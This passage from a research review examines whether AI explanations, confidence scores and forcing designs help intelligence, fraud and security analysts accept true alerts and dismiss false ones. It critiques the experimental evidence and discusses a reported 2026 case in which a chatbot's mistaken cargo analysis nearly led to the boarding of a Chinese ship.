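The second experiment used text. Hood recruited 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the NGA, who counted the spelling and grammatical errors in four passages. All of them learned about both displays. Half could then choose which one to use, and Hood assigned one to the other half.

Of the 62 people who could choose their display, 55 (89%) finished, compared with 28 (45%) of the 62 who could not. This is the clearest result in the monograph, because people were randomly assigned to have a choice or not. But everyone had seen both displays, so some people without a choice may have quit because they were annoyed at being refused the simpler one. A group that had never heard of the alternative might have stayed. Among those who chose and finished, 38 took the number alone and 17 took the table.

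| Mean counting error in the text task | Number only | Table of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Hood assigned the display | 4.83 | 3.04 |
| Participants chose the display | 3.35 | 3.46 |

When people had no choice of display, they again did better with the table, but when they could choose, error was almost the same with both displays. Hood concludes that letting analysts choose may matter more than giving them more explanation, and his summary states that they are more accurate with a choice, whichever display they pick. The figures show only that people who chose the number did better than people who had to use it. The group with the lowest error had to use the table, and the effect of choice averaged over both displays was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

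Even the narrower claim depends on who stayed in the study. More than half of the people without a choice had left, and the 28 who finished were split evenly between the two displays, so each mean in the top row comes from about 14 people. The busiest or most skilled editors may have left first, which could explain why those shown the number did worse than the choice group. Careless people leaving can't explain it, because those who remained should then have done better. In the bottom row, people picked their own display, so a difference between the columns could be due to the people as much as the displays.

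People did not follow the AI more closely in any condition, so Hood suggests that those who did better had worked harder. That is possible, but he also reports that people with a choice did not spend more time on the task.

Some results in the monograph's main text are wrong, so the appendices are the better source to quote. For the text task, the main text gives mean errors of 3.30 with the table and 3.90 without, then gives the same two figures for self-reported reliance. The correct mean errors are those in the appendix, shown above.

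The monograph is also inconsistent about how much people thought they relied on the AI. According to its key findings, people reported relying on the advice more when it came with more explanation. In the imagery task, they reported relying on it less, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). In the text task, one appendix table gives 3.90 for the number alone and 3.30 for the table of models, but the figures in a second appendix table, which breaks the results down by choice, average to the reverse. One of the two appendix tables must have its labels swapped, so the direction of the text-task result is unknown.

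The findings on dislike are also unclear. According to the results section, the table of models reduced analysts' dislike of the AI, but the discussion describes a strong emotional preference for the number alone.

These problems make the monograph a poor source on how analysts feel about explanations, but they don't affect the main accuracy result in the imagery task, on which the text and the appendix agree.

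### What analysts ask for

Researchers can learn from interviews what kind of explanation analysts would find useful, which Hood's statistical table was not designed to test. Knack, Carter and Babuta studied this in Britain for the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, in *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022). According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, they consulted people involved in this work and found that machine learning could help analysts sift large amounts of data and decide what to look at first. They stressed that much depends on the analyst's expertise, and that developers need to understand the conditions in which analysts work.

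The study also criticised work on explainability for concentrating too much on mathematics. Hood's table is a good example. An imagery analyst knows a great deal about cars, shadows and camera angles, but to use the table she had to compare information criteria, and that knowledge didn't help.

The information an analyst needs also changes during an investigation. A well-tested score could be enough when she is sorting the courier queue. Before she recommends that police question the man, she needs to know where the record of his phone call came from and whether anyone has confirmed who owns the number. A single explanation beside the alert is likely to be too long to read while sorting the queue and not detailed enough to support a recommendation to police.

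Dorton and Harper interviewed people in American intelligence work for *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022). They used the critical incident technique, asking people to describe particular occasions when they had gained or lost trust in an AI system. The two most common factors were how well the system performed and whether people could understand it. Most incidents involved more than one factor.

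The interviews are good evidence that explanations matter to analysts, but much weaker evidence that explanations improve their decisions. They were about trust, and people can misremember why they came to trust something. An analyst who accepted a false alert because the reasons sounded convincing, and never found out it was false, would remember the explanation as having worked.

An analyst's trust can also depend on her colleagues. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, analyses cases in which someone's trust in an AI changed because of how other people interacted with it, beyond any effect of its reputation or others' recommendations. The courier analyst might stop trusting the alerts after she learns that a colleague closes most of them unread, even though the system has not changed. Researchers can't observe this effect in experiments where each participant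 works alone.

Other research has produced guidance and tools. *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence in Intelligence Analysis*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, draws on workshops and on reviews of how different disciplines think about explanation. It offers a framework and guidelines, and applies the framework to a use case. In *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*, Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) describe CISpaces, a tool they developed with professional analysts to help weigh competing hypotheses when information is conflicting or incomplete.

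In the courier case, a tool like CISpaces could show two hypotheses together, that the man is a courier and that he called a garage about his car. This suits intelligence analysis better than a list of weights. Toniolo and colleagues had experts evaluate CISpaces. Experts can judge whether a tool fits their work, but measuring how many wrong conclusions it prevents would require comparing analysts with and without it.

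### Grading AI against analysts' own standards

American analysts already have rules for explaining their conclusions. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets out nine standards for their written work. Among other things, they must describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from their own assumptions, and consider alternatives.

The directive also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in her judgement. An analyst following it should have little confidence in a courier score of 0.87, even though the score looks like a likelihood, because so few alerts in the queue are true. She should also be able to say what else could account for the man's phone records. She can't learn from a feature attribution how well the system has performed on people like him or what the innocent explanation would be.

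In 2020, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen adapted the nine standards into a checklist for AI systems, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST). A user rates how well a system meets each standard, as a reviewer might grade an analyst's report.

Salehi and colleagues tested the checklist in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2024). They built one system for checking people's identities at a security screening post and another for summarising text for an investigation. Each system had one version that followed the MAST standards closely and one that did not. 177 people with relevant expertise used and rated the systems. The versions that followed the standards generally got higher MAST ratings, and people who rated a system highly on MAST also tended to report trusting it. But Salehi and colleagues warn that higher ratings may not lead to better joint performance by the person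 and the system.

Buçinca and colleagues found the same gap between attitudes and decisions with photographs of meals. The gap seriously limits a checklist that agencies might use to approve a system, since a well-presented system could score highly and still leave people accepting its errors. The correlation with trust is also less informative than it looks, because the same people gave both ratings, and someone who likes a system will probably rate it well on everything. The two versions of each system differed in many ways, so the results can't be attributed to explanations specifically.

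### Experiments with the public

Two larger projects gave members of the public tasks loosely based on intelligence or military work. Both show that people's response to advice can change for reasons unrelated to whether the advice is right, though neither tested explanations.

Hood asked online workers to act as film producers and decide which films to make, using invented posters and recommendations from an AI called Artemis. He meant the task to resemble an analyst's decision about whether to accept an intelligence product. Artemis either described success as "likely" or gave it a 75% probability. The two are equivalent under ICD 203, which defines "likely" as 55% to 80%. For some participants, the format changed between the practice round and the real one.

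Hood also manipulated how expert people felt. Everyone read some tips and took a quiz, but for half the people the tips did not help with the quiz. In an experiment with 157 people, those who felt inexpert accepted an average of 4.5 recommendations when the format had changed and 3.9 when it had not. Those who felt expert accepted 4.2 when it had changed and 4.4 when it had not. An earlier experiment with 103 people found a similar pattern, which the monograph calls significant although it misses the usual cut-off (p = 0.07).

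Hood suggests that the change of format drew attention to the recommendation, and that people who doubted their own judgement then relied on it. The change might have been expected to look like a fault and make people warier. The result is fragile, however, because when the format changed, those who felt inexpert did not accept significantly more advice than those who felt expert (p = 0.31). The "right" choice in the task was whatever most people had chosen in an earlier test, so the study can't show whether anyone relied on the AI too much. Hood also acknowledges that a few minutes of flattering quiz results are a poor substitute for an analyst's years of experience.

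Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, and some received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent they made the adviser sound and asked participants about their knowledge and experience of AI.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The task's difficulty and the adviser's supposed competence also affected people's answers.

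The experiment casts doubt on the idea that users share a single tendency, towards either too much trust or too little, that one kind of display could correct. It can't establish that a short introduction to AI would do analysts more harm than good by moving them from the first group into the second, because Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people their level of knowledge. People who know a little about AI may differ from others in age, education or enthusiasm for technology. Analysts also have training, time and colleagues that survey respondents lack.

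### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. The report relied on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The ship was in the Middle East in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An analyst working for US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with its cargo list. As Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026) relays the story, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as components for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence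 report, and sent it out.

The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called it off. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

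Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made the claim up. The chatbot may instead have misread an ambiguous entry in the cargo list, which an analyst would need to catch in a different way.

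None of these accounts mentions an explanation from the chatbot, so the case is not evidence for or against explanations. If the sources are right, it is an example of overreliance. The analyst accepted the chatbot's wrong answer, and commanders then treated the report as ordinary intelligence, apparently without knowing that a chatbot had identified the cargo. ICD 203 requires analysts to describe their sources and methods so that readers can judge them. A reader who knew about the chatbot might have asked for the cargo list much earlier.

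This is a concern for senior officials as well as analysts, because officials usually see only the finished assessment, not the data or the system behind it. An explanation on the analyst's screen doesn't help them if she leaves it out of her report. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a later Turing Institute report on British intelligence, examines what has to be in place before intelligence produced with AI can safely inform national security decisions.

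The case also does not show how often such errors happen. CNN's sources said that there had been comparable mistakes before, and that the military had no common standard for catching them. But journalists are more likely to hear about an error that nearly starts a war than about correct answers or errors that nobody notices.

### Have analysts' false alarms been measured?

None of these studies compares how many false alarms analysts accept with and without explanations. Hood's imagery task comes closest, because every hatchback that an analyst counts as a saloon is a kind of false alarm. But he recorded only the total count for each image. If an analyst misses *M* saloons and wrongly counts *F* other vehicles, her error is

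| *F* − *M* |

The lower error with the table of models could mean fewer false alarms, fewer misses, or only a closer balance between the two, because misses and false alarms cancel out in this measure. An analyst who misses six saloons and counts six hatchbacks as saloons has an error of 0, while one whose only mistake is to miss two saloons has an error of 2, although her work is far better.

To separate them, a trial would have to record the decision on each vehicle or alert. It would also need a real detector, so that the advice was wrong for reasons an explanation could reveal. Hood recommends that agencies judge AI by the joint results of the analyst and the system, not just by the system's false positives and false negatives. His own experiments measured joint results, but only for counting.

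Such a trial would require analysts to review many alerts because few alerts in a realistic queue are true. Suppose that analysts accept 60% of true alerts without explanations, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. By the usual calculation, they would need about 350 true alerts in each group. In the courier queue, where one alert in 112 is true, each group would have to review about 40,000 alerts.

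An agency could avoid this by adding old, solved cases to the queue without telling the analysts which they were. It would have to add few enough that analysts still expected most alerts to be false, because people who expect real couriers will probably accept more alerts of every kind.

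## Can explanations help reviewers dismiss false alarms and keep true ones?

An analyst who reviews the courier alerts is running a second test on people the system has already flagged. She does better when she keeps a larger share of the true alerts for investigation and a smaller share of the false ones. Most experiments on explanations instead report accuracy or agreement, and readers may not be able to work out either share from one of those figures alone.

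### Review as a second test

The *odds* that an alert is true are the number of true alerts divided by the number of false ones. The courier queue holds 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so the odds are about 1 to 111. If the analyst keeps a share *t* of the true alerts and a share *f* of the false ones, she ends up with 90 × *t* true alerts and 10,000 × *f* false ones. The same works for any queue:

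odds after review = odds before review × (*t* / *f*)

| What the reviewer keeps | True alerts kept | False alerts kept | *t* / *f* | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 90 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 80% of all alerts | 72 | 8,000 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 90% of the true, 5% of the false | 81 | 500 | 18 | 14% |
| 50% of the true, 1% of the false | 45 | 100 | 50 | 31% |

Suppose an analyst keeps half of the true alerts and half of the false ones, and explanations then persuade her to keep 80% of each. She now finds 27 more couriers and opens 3,000 more files on innocent people, but her precision is still 0.9%. Her agency could have got the same result by telling her to be less strict. An explanation improves her judgement only if it widens the gap between the share of true alerts she keeps (*t*) and the share of false alerts she keeps (*f*).

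The ratio isn't the only thing that matters. The reviewer in the last row has the highest precision but dismisses half the couriers. Compared with the reviewer in the row above, she avoids 400 more false alarms but misses 36 more couriers, which is a bad trade if missing a courier is more than about 11 times as bad as investigating an innocent person.

Researchers also have to measure both shares on alerts. The innocent people in the queue are the ones the system rated most like couriers, so an analyst who can easily tell couriers from ordinary travellers may do much worse on alerts.

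### Spam emails judged in four seconds

In *Sage Advice* (2021), Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, studied a simple version of this sorting task. They wanted to help a security team that checks suspicious emails by hand, but their 200 participants were online workers. Each judged 80 emails, half of them spam, from the sender's name, the subject line and whether the email contained a link, an attachment or a photo.

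Participants saw a model's verdict on every email. For four-fifths of the emails, they also saw three or seven features of the email, with a graph or table of how much each had affected the verdict. Some participants had a model that was right half the time, and others had one that was right 88% of the time. The accuracy and response times below come from Smith, Acquesta and colleagues (2021), in *SAGE Intrusion Detection System*, the full report on the project.

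| Explanation | Accuracy, 50% model | Accuracy, 88% model | Seconds per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 73% | 3.8 |
| Three features, graph | 57% | 74% | 4.0–4.2 |
| Three features, table | 57% | 74% | 4.0–4.1 |
| Seven features, graph | 57% | 72% | 4.0–4.2 |
| Seven features, table | 58% | 74% | 4.2 |

Explanations made almost no difference to accuracy. For the 50% model, this also shows what happened to the gap between the two shares. Let *a* be the share of right verdicts that people followed and *b* the share of wrong ones. Half of the verdicts were right, so

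accuracy = ½ × *a* + ½ × (1 − *b*), which gives *a* − *b* = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 57% means a gap of 14 points between *a* and *b*. The gap was 14 points without explanations and 14 to 16 points with them, so the explanations barely widened it. People followed about 74% of this model's verdicts overall, so *a* was about 81% and *b* about 67%. If the courier analyst kept 81% of true alerts and 67% of false ones, her precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.1%.

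These shares combine "spam" verdicts, which are alerts, with "not spam" verdicts, which aren't. Smith and colleagues give the separate results for hits and false alarms only in a chart. People corrected false alarms more often when the model was right 88% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may have learned what spam looks like from a mostly reliable model.

The researchers also found that explanations could do harm. When the 88% model labelled a spam email harmless, people were less likely to notice the mistake with three of the four kinds of explanation than with none. Each participant saw only one such email with each display, so the finding needs repeating. It also concerns misses, which the courier analyst never sees. According to the report's abstract, explanations may also persuade people to accept false positives, but the spam experiment supports this much less strongly.

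Its main weakness is how the researchers produced the model's errors. They took emails that a real model had classified correctly and reversed the classification, but left the features and weights unchanged. The explanation shown with a false alarm therefore listed the features that had led the model to classify the email as harmless. The explanation for a real false alarm would list the features that led to the wrong classification, and those may be much more convincing.

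### Fraud analysts at an online shop

Fraud review is closer to intelligence work because the reviewers are professionals and the cases are real. In *How can I choose an explainer* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three fraud analysts judged card payments to an online shop. They saw the transaction data alone, with a model's risk score, or with both the score and an explanation. The explanations came from the feature-attribution methods LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Half of the transactions were fraudulent.

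The analysts were most accurate when they saw only the data, though they also took the longest. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate. Adding an explanation to the score recovered some of the lost accuracy. Explanations therefore helped compared with the score alone, but the analysts would have made better decisions without any help from the model.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, new transactions and a more realistic setup. Each condition had 500 transactions, and the fraud rate was 15%, the actual rate among the cases that analysts review. The analysts could now pass a difficult case to a senior colleague instead of accepting or rejecting it. The researchers also added random and irrelevant explanations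 to check whether any benefit came from the explanations' content. They found no evidence that the real explanations improved decisions.

If a reviewer is three times as likely to keep a true alert as a false one, the share of her kept alerts that are true still depends on the mix of true and false alerts she receives. Similarly, the share of a detector's alerts that are true depends on the mix of cases it screens.

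| Queue | Share true before review | Share true after review |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, balanced mix | 50% | 75% |
| Fraud, actual mix | 15% | 35% |
| Courier alerts | 0.9% | 2.6% |

Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost money. For an order worth *v*, they set the two costs as

C_FA = (β + δ × λ) × *v* and C_miss = α × *v*

Here β is the chance that the shop loses the sale when it blocks an honest customer, δ is the chance that it loses the customer for good, and λ is the customer's future spending as a multiple of this order. The weight α covers the lost goods, the bank's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. The researchers added up the costs of an analyst's errors and divided the total by what the shop would have earned from perfect decisions. An error on a $1,000 order therefore counts 50 times as much as the same error on a $20 order, and an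 explanation that helps only with cheap orders improves the result very little.

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the mix, the measure and the analysts' options at once, so the two studies don't show which change made the apparent benefit disappear. Their study also had only three analysts, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Valerie Chen and Ameet Talwalkar, who worked on the second study, were less cautious a year later in *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023), where they wrote that explanations do not help with fraud detection or with matching papers to peer reviewers.

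One reason may be that explanations repeat much of the model's information, and analysts mainly see cases where that information wasn't enough to decide. The shop's system scores each transaction from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approves those below 500, which is 82.1% of them, and rejects the 3.2% with the highest scores. Analysts mainly review the transactions in between, such as one that scores 560.

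### Security alerts in real work

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, a later study by Sandia researchers Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, recorded how 11 analysts in a working security team handled alerts about files that might contain malicious software. To explain the alerts, a new display listed the features that had most influenced the model, with red bars for those that suggested an attack and green bars for those that suggested a harmless file.

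Over 79 days, the model triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. In the 36 days before the new display arrived, they opened an older form of explanation for 2 of the 9 alerts they promoted. In the 43 days afterwards, they opened the new form for 2 of the 8 they promoted. The researchers found no change in how often analysts agreed with the model, but four cases are far too few to detect a change.

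Nyre-Yu and colleagues analysed only the promoted alerts, so their results don't show how many of the other 2,817 the analysts were right to dismiss. Nor were the promoted alerts necessarily true. The model had labelled 11 of the 17 files harmless. The analysts agreed on 10, and the last was still under investigation. Neither *t* nor *f* can be calculated from these results.

The study is more informative about why analysts ignored the explanations. The display was behind a menu in a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training. A better location might have solved the first problem. But analysts could also look at the suspicious file and consult other tools they already trusted, which was often a faster way to reach a decision than finding out why one of several detectors had raised an alert. A reviewer with direct evidence about a case may be right to skip the explanation.

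Such studies are rare. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, found user studies in only 14% of cases. Eriksson and Grov (2023) also noted a lack of research on how much explanations help analysts in security centres.

### Simulated security alerts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) reports the most favourable recent result. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. They saw four alerts with each of four displays.

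| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 |
| Confidence score with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 |

The counterfactual display told people what would have lowered an alert's priority, and sometimes let them change the inputs with sliders. People seem to have benefited from examining the AI's reasoning. But no group saw the recommendation alone, so we can't tell how much any display added to it. Rajhans doesn't report hits and false alarms separately, or how many of the alerts were real threats. If most of them were false, a display could score well by making people dismiss more alerts.

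The statistics are also surprisingly strong for so little data. With four alerts per display, one lucky guess changes a person's score by 25 percentage points. With the usual amount of chance variation, the main statistical test would give a value of about 3, which is barely significant. Rajhans reports 18.4, which would require participants' scores to be remarkably similar. Rajhans also works for a company that sells security software, and describes the study's design advice as preliminary. The result is weak evidence that counterfactuals work, though it does justify testing them properly.

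Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people with technical experience, not all of them security analysts, work through a series of simulated alerts. They report that people accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive, even if the quality of the alert was the same. If so, assertive wording would raise both *t* and *f*. They also report that people who met misleading recommendations early kept overruling the AI after it improved.

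Both findings are plausible, but the account of the experiment makes them hard to interpret. Malamas and Koutras write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, yet they compare people who saw early errors with people who apparently didn't. They don't explain how these groups arose, so the difference may have come from the people themselves rather than the early errors.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) simulates reviewers who follow fixed rules on a public collection of network records, so it has no human results. One simulated reviewer sees poorly calibrated confidence scores and investigates only alerts scored above 0.7. Another sees corrected scores and uses a threshold based on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, that threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%. The first reviewer misses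 more attacks, but the researchers built in this result by giving that reviewer such a high threshold. Real analysts might respond to the same scores differently.

The threshold is still useful for judging a queue as a group. At that ratio of costs, the queue is worth investigating if the reviewer keeps 90% of true courier alerts and 5% of false ones, because 14% of the alerts kept are true. It is not worth investigating if the reviewer keeps 80% of both true and false alerts.

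### Why the explanation of a false alarm looks sound

An explanation of a false alarm can be completely truthful, as with the call to the garage, because innocent people sometimes do the same things as couriers. These experiments share this problem, and better design may not remove it.

The Sandia emails are a real example of this. Links appeared in 88% of the spam emails and 28% of the harmless ones. Half of the emails in the experiment were spam, so 76% of the emails with a link were spam. In an inbox where 1% of emails are spam, that figure would be about 3%. In both cases, "This email contains a link" would accurately describe the model's reasons and sound equally convincing.

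The reason is even less useful to someone who reviews only alerts, because the system already used it to decide which cases to flag. If every alert cites a link, a reviewer who keeps the alerts that cite one will keep every alert, true or false, and *t* / *f* will be 1. Jesus and colleagues found a mild version of this problem. Their analysts liked LIME least, probably because its explanations varied much less from case to case than those of the other methods.

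Simple rules have the same weakness. *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (Graham, Kukla and colleagues, 2021) uses data from software that watches for employees who might misuse a company's files. The customer studied had over 15,000 users and had collected nearly 900,000 alerts about broken rules in 27 months. More than 13,500 of those users, about nine in ten, had triggered at least one alert. Each alert could correctly name the rule that the person had broken, but with so many users breaking rules, that does very little to help a reviewer identify who is stealing files.

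One pseudo-account had produced over 100,000 alerts by repeatedly setting off the same alert on the same application. The reason given in any one of those alerts would have looked as sound as the reason in a real case. The researchers noticed the problem only when they looked at how often the alert repeated.

The leader of the customer's security group told Graham and colleagues that they valued alerts from rules more than alerts from the AI. The analysts had helped write the rules and understood what triggered them, whereas the AI seemed like a black box. This is an opinion from one interview. The researchers also ran a survey, which received eight replies, but they didn't test whether analysts made better decisions with the alerts they understood.

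This assumes explanations are faithful to the model, and many aren't. Smith and colleagues found that none of the explanation methods they examined matched the model properly, partly because the methods assume each input acts independently. But even with a perfect explanation, reviewers would have the same difficulty with innocent people who fit the pattern.

### What would separate true alerts from false ones

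To dismiss false alarms more often than true ones, the analyst needs information that differs between couriers and the innocent people who resemble them. The most promising source is evidence the model did not use. In the fraud studies, a senior analyst could contact the customer and ask whether they had tried to make the purchase. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this as much more likely to lead to the right decision, but far more expensive.

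The courier analyst could look up who holds the number each suspect called. Suppose it belongs to an ordinary business or a relative in 95% of the false alerts and 10% of the true ones. If she dismisses those cases, she keeps 5% of the false alerts and 90% of the true ones, so 14% of the remaining alerts are true, as in the first table. At five minutes each, checking all 10,090 alerts would take about 840 hours. Investigating the remaining 581 would then take about 1,740 working days, compared with more than 30,000 for the whole queue. An explanation might save time by showing her which number to look up, but the answer would come from the phone company's records.

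An explanation could also show how often similar alerts have been true. Suppose that 45 of the 90 true alerts and 1,000 of the 10,000 false ones rest mainly on bank transfers. Those alerts are then true 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the rest. An analyst who saw these rates beside each alert would know which to open first. The rates would need to come from many past cases, not just two or three.

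Such records can mislead if analysts investigate some kinds of alert more than others. If they always dismiss alerts based on phone calls, they will never confirm that one identified a courier, and the recorded precision of those alerts will be zero even if many are correct. An agency could correct for this by investigating a random sample of dismissed alerts.

Engineers could also use these records to adjust the scores, so analysts wouldn't have to interpret the reasons. Feature attributions may be more useful to engineers than to reviewers for this purpose. After the live trial, Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three people who maintained the model and found them more interested than the analysts in checking its outputs. An engineer who notices that hundreds of false alarms rest on calls to the same garage can correct them all at once, so analysts don't have to discover this separately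 in every file.

The screen could also suggest a likely innocent explanation, such as "many people who call this number are customers of a garage." This would alert the analyst to a possibility that the list of weights leaves out and give her something to check. But a courier might use a garage as cover, and a language model can write a plausible innocent story about almost anyone. The explanation helps only if she can test it, for example by asking the garage whether it repaired the man's car.

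None of the spam, fraud or security studies compared reviewers who had such information with reviewers who saw only the model's reasons. Fraud review would be a good place to test this, because researchers can use past transactions with known outcomes. They could show every analyst the same scores and explanations, also show a randomly chosen half the past precision of similar alerts, and count how many frauds and honest customers each group blocks.

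## What else helps people rely on AI correctly?

Besides explaining the AI's recommendations, an agency could make the analyst decide before she sees the AI's answer, tell her how likely an alert is to be true, give her evidence without a recommendation, or train her on cases with known outcomes. Any of these could reduce overreliance just by making her reject more advice, so we need to know how often she accepts good advice as well as bad.

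### Deciding before the AI answers

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table pools these three forcing designs.

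| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points but hardly changed overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply how often people accepted its correct suggestions:

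at once: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 ≈ 72%

with forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 ≈ 67%

People with forcing therefore rejected more good advice too, but the increase was smaller than for bad advice, so they got somewhat better at telling the two apart. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss on its correct suggestions cancelled most of the gain on its wrong ones. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people would still have done much better without it.

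The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that it helps to make your own decision before seeing the AI's. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by asking 298 people to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, while others made their own prediction first. Within each group, about half also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction. The AI was wrong about four of the students.

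Deciding first increased overreliance, with or without explanations. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high, and people took 16.4 minutes on average to finish the study instead of 13.8. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's view. The study had only four wrong predictions and no real consequences, so the result may not hold elsewhere, but it is evidence against deciding first as a general remedy.

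The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. People could see the AI's mistake about a meal in the photograph, because the AI had missed the starchiest food on the plate. They can't tell from a student's grades that a prediction about graduation is wrong. Looking at the case first could help people catch visible mistakes like the one about the meal, but do little to help them catch a wrong prediction about graduation, which is closer to the courier analyst's problem.

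She also can't easily judge a record before she knows the system's answer, because the alert itself reveals it. To hide that answer, the agency would have to mix the flagged records with ones the system had not flagged. With one unflagged record for every alert, she would have to read 20,180 records instead of 10,090.

### Confidence scores that match and mislead

A confidence score could help the analyst choose which advice to follow without making her more suspicious of all of it. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026), 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles. After each answer, they saw a simulated AI's answer, shown with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles.

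On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw its advice. On another seven, its confidence was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one, and accuracy rose by only 2 points.

The 20-point gain overstates what a well-calibrated system could achieve. The researchers matched confidence to correctness in each case, which they could do only because they already knew the answers. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 answers a confidence of 90%, about 10 of them will be wrong despite their high scores. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may have contributed to the gain.

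The study does show how strongly people respond to the confidence label. Fregosi and colleagues looked at cases where a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. They calculated a ratio that is above 1 when people kept their own answer more often than they switched to the AI's. It was 0.5 when the label showed high confidence and 6.0 when it showed low confidence. People also resisted wrong advice better when the label showed low confidence. A low-confidence label therefore reduces overreliance by making people ignore the AI whether it is right or wrong, so it is useful only if the AI is wrong more often in those cases.

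In the courier queue, even the false alarms have scores of at least 0.80. Engineers could rescale the scores so that the man's 0.87 became, say, 1%. That figure would be accurate, but it might lead the analyst to dismiss him. A 1% chance can still justify a check under the threshold cost rule, so she would need to see the score beside the level at which the agency wants her to act.

Even accurate confidence scores may not be enough to improve decisions. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) note that in several earlier experiments, people relied on the AI more when its confidence was high but made no better decisions overall. One reason they give is that people weigh the AI's confidence against their own, which is often badly calibrated.

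### Alarms that state how likely they are to be true

Du and colleagues compared three ways of telling people how reliable a detector is. Sixty students at the University of Michigan steered a simulated swarm of drones while looking for people in its photographs. They could see only one task at a time, so checking the photographs hurt their steering. Threats appeared in 30% of the trials, and a detector raised an alert when it found one.

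One group knew the detector's overall accuracy, and another knew its hit rate and the share of harmless trials on which it gave no alarm. The third knew its predictive values, which are its precision and the chance of no threat when it gives no alarm. Everyone used both a less reliable and a more reliable detector. The table shows the results for the less reliable one.

| What people knew about the detector | Left the photographs unchecked when it was silent | Reported a threat without checking after an alert |
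|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (74%) | 47% | 32% |
| Predictive values (54% for alerts, 92% for silence) | 84% | 18% |
| Hit rate (87%) and correct-rejection rate (69%) | 38% | 33% |

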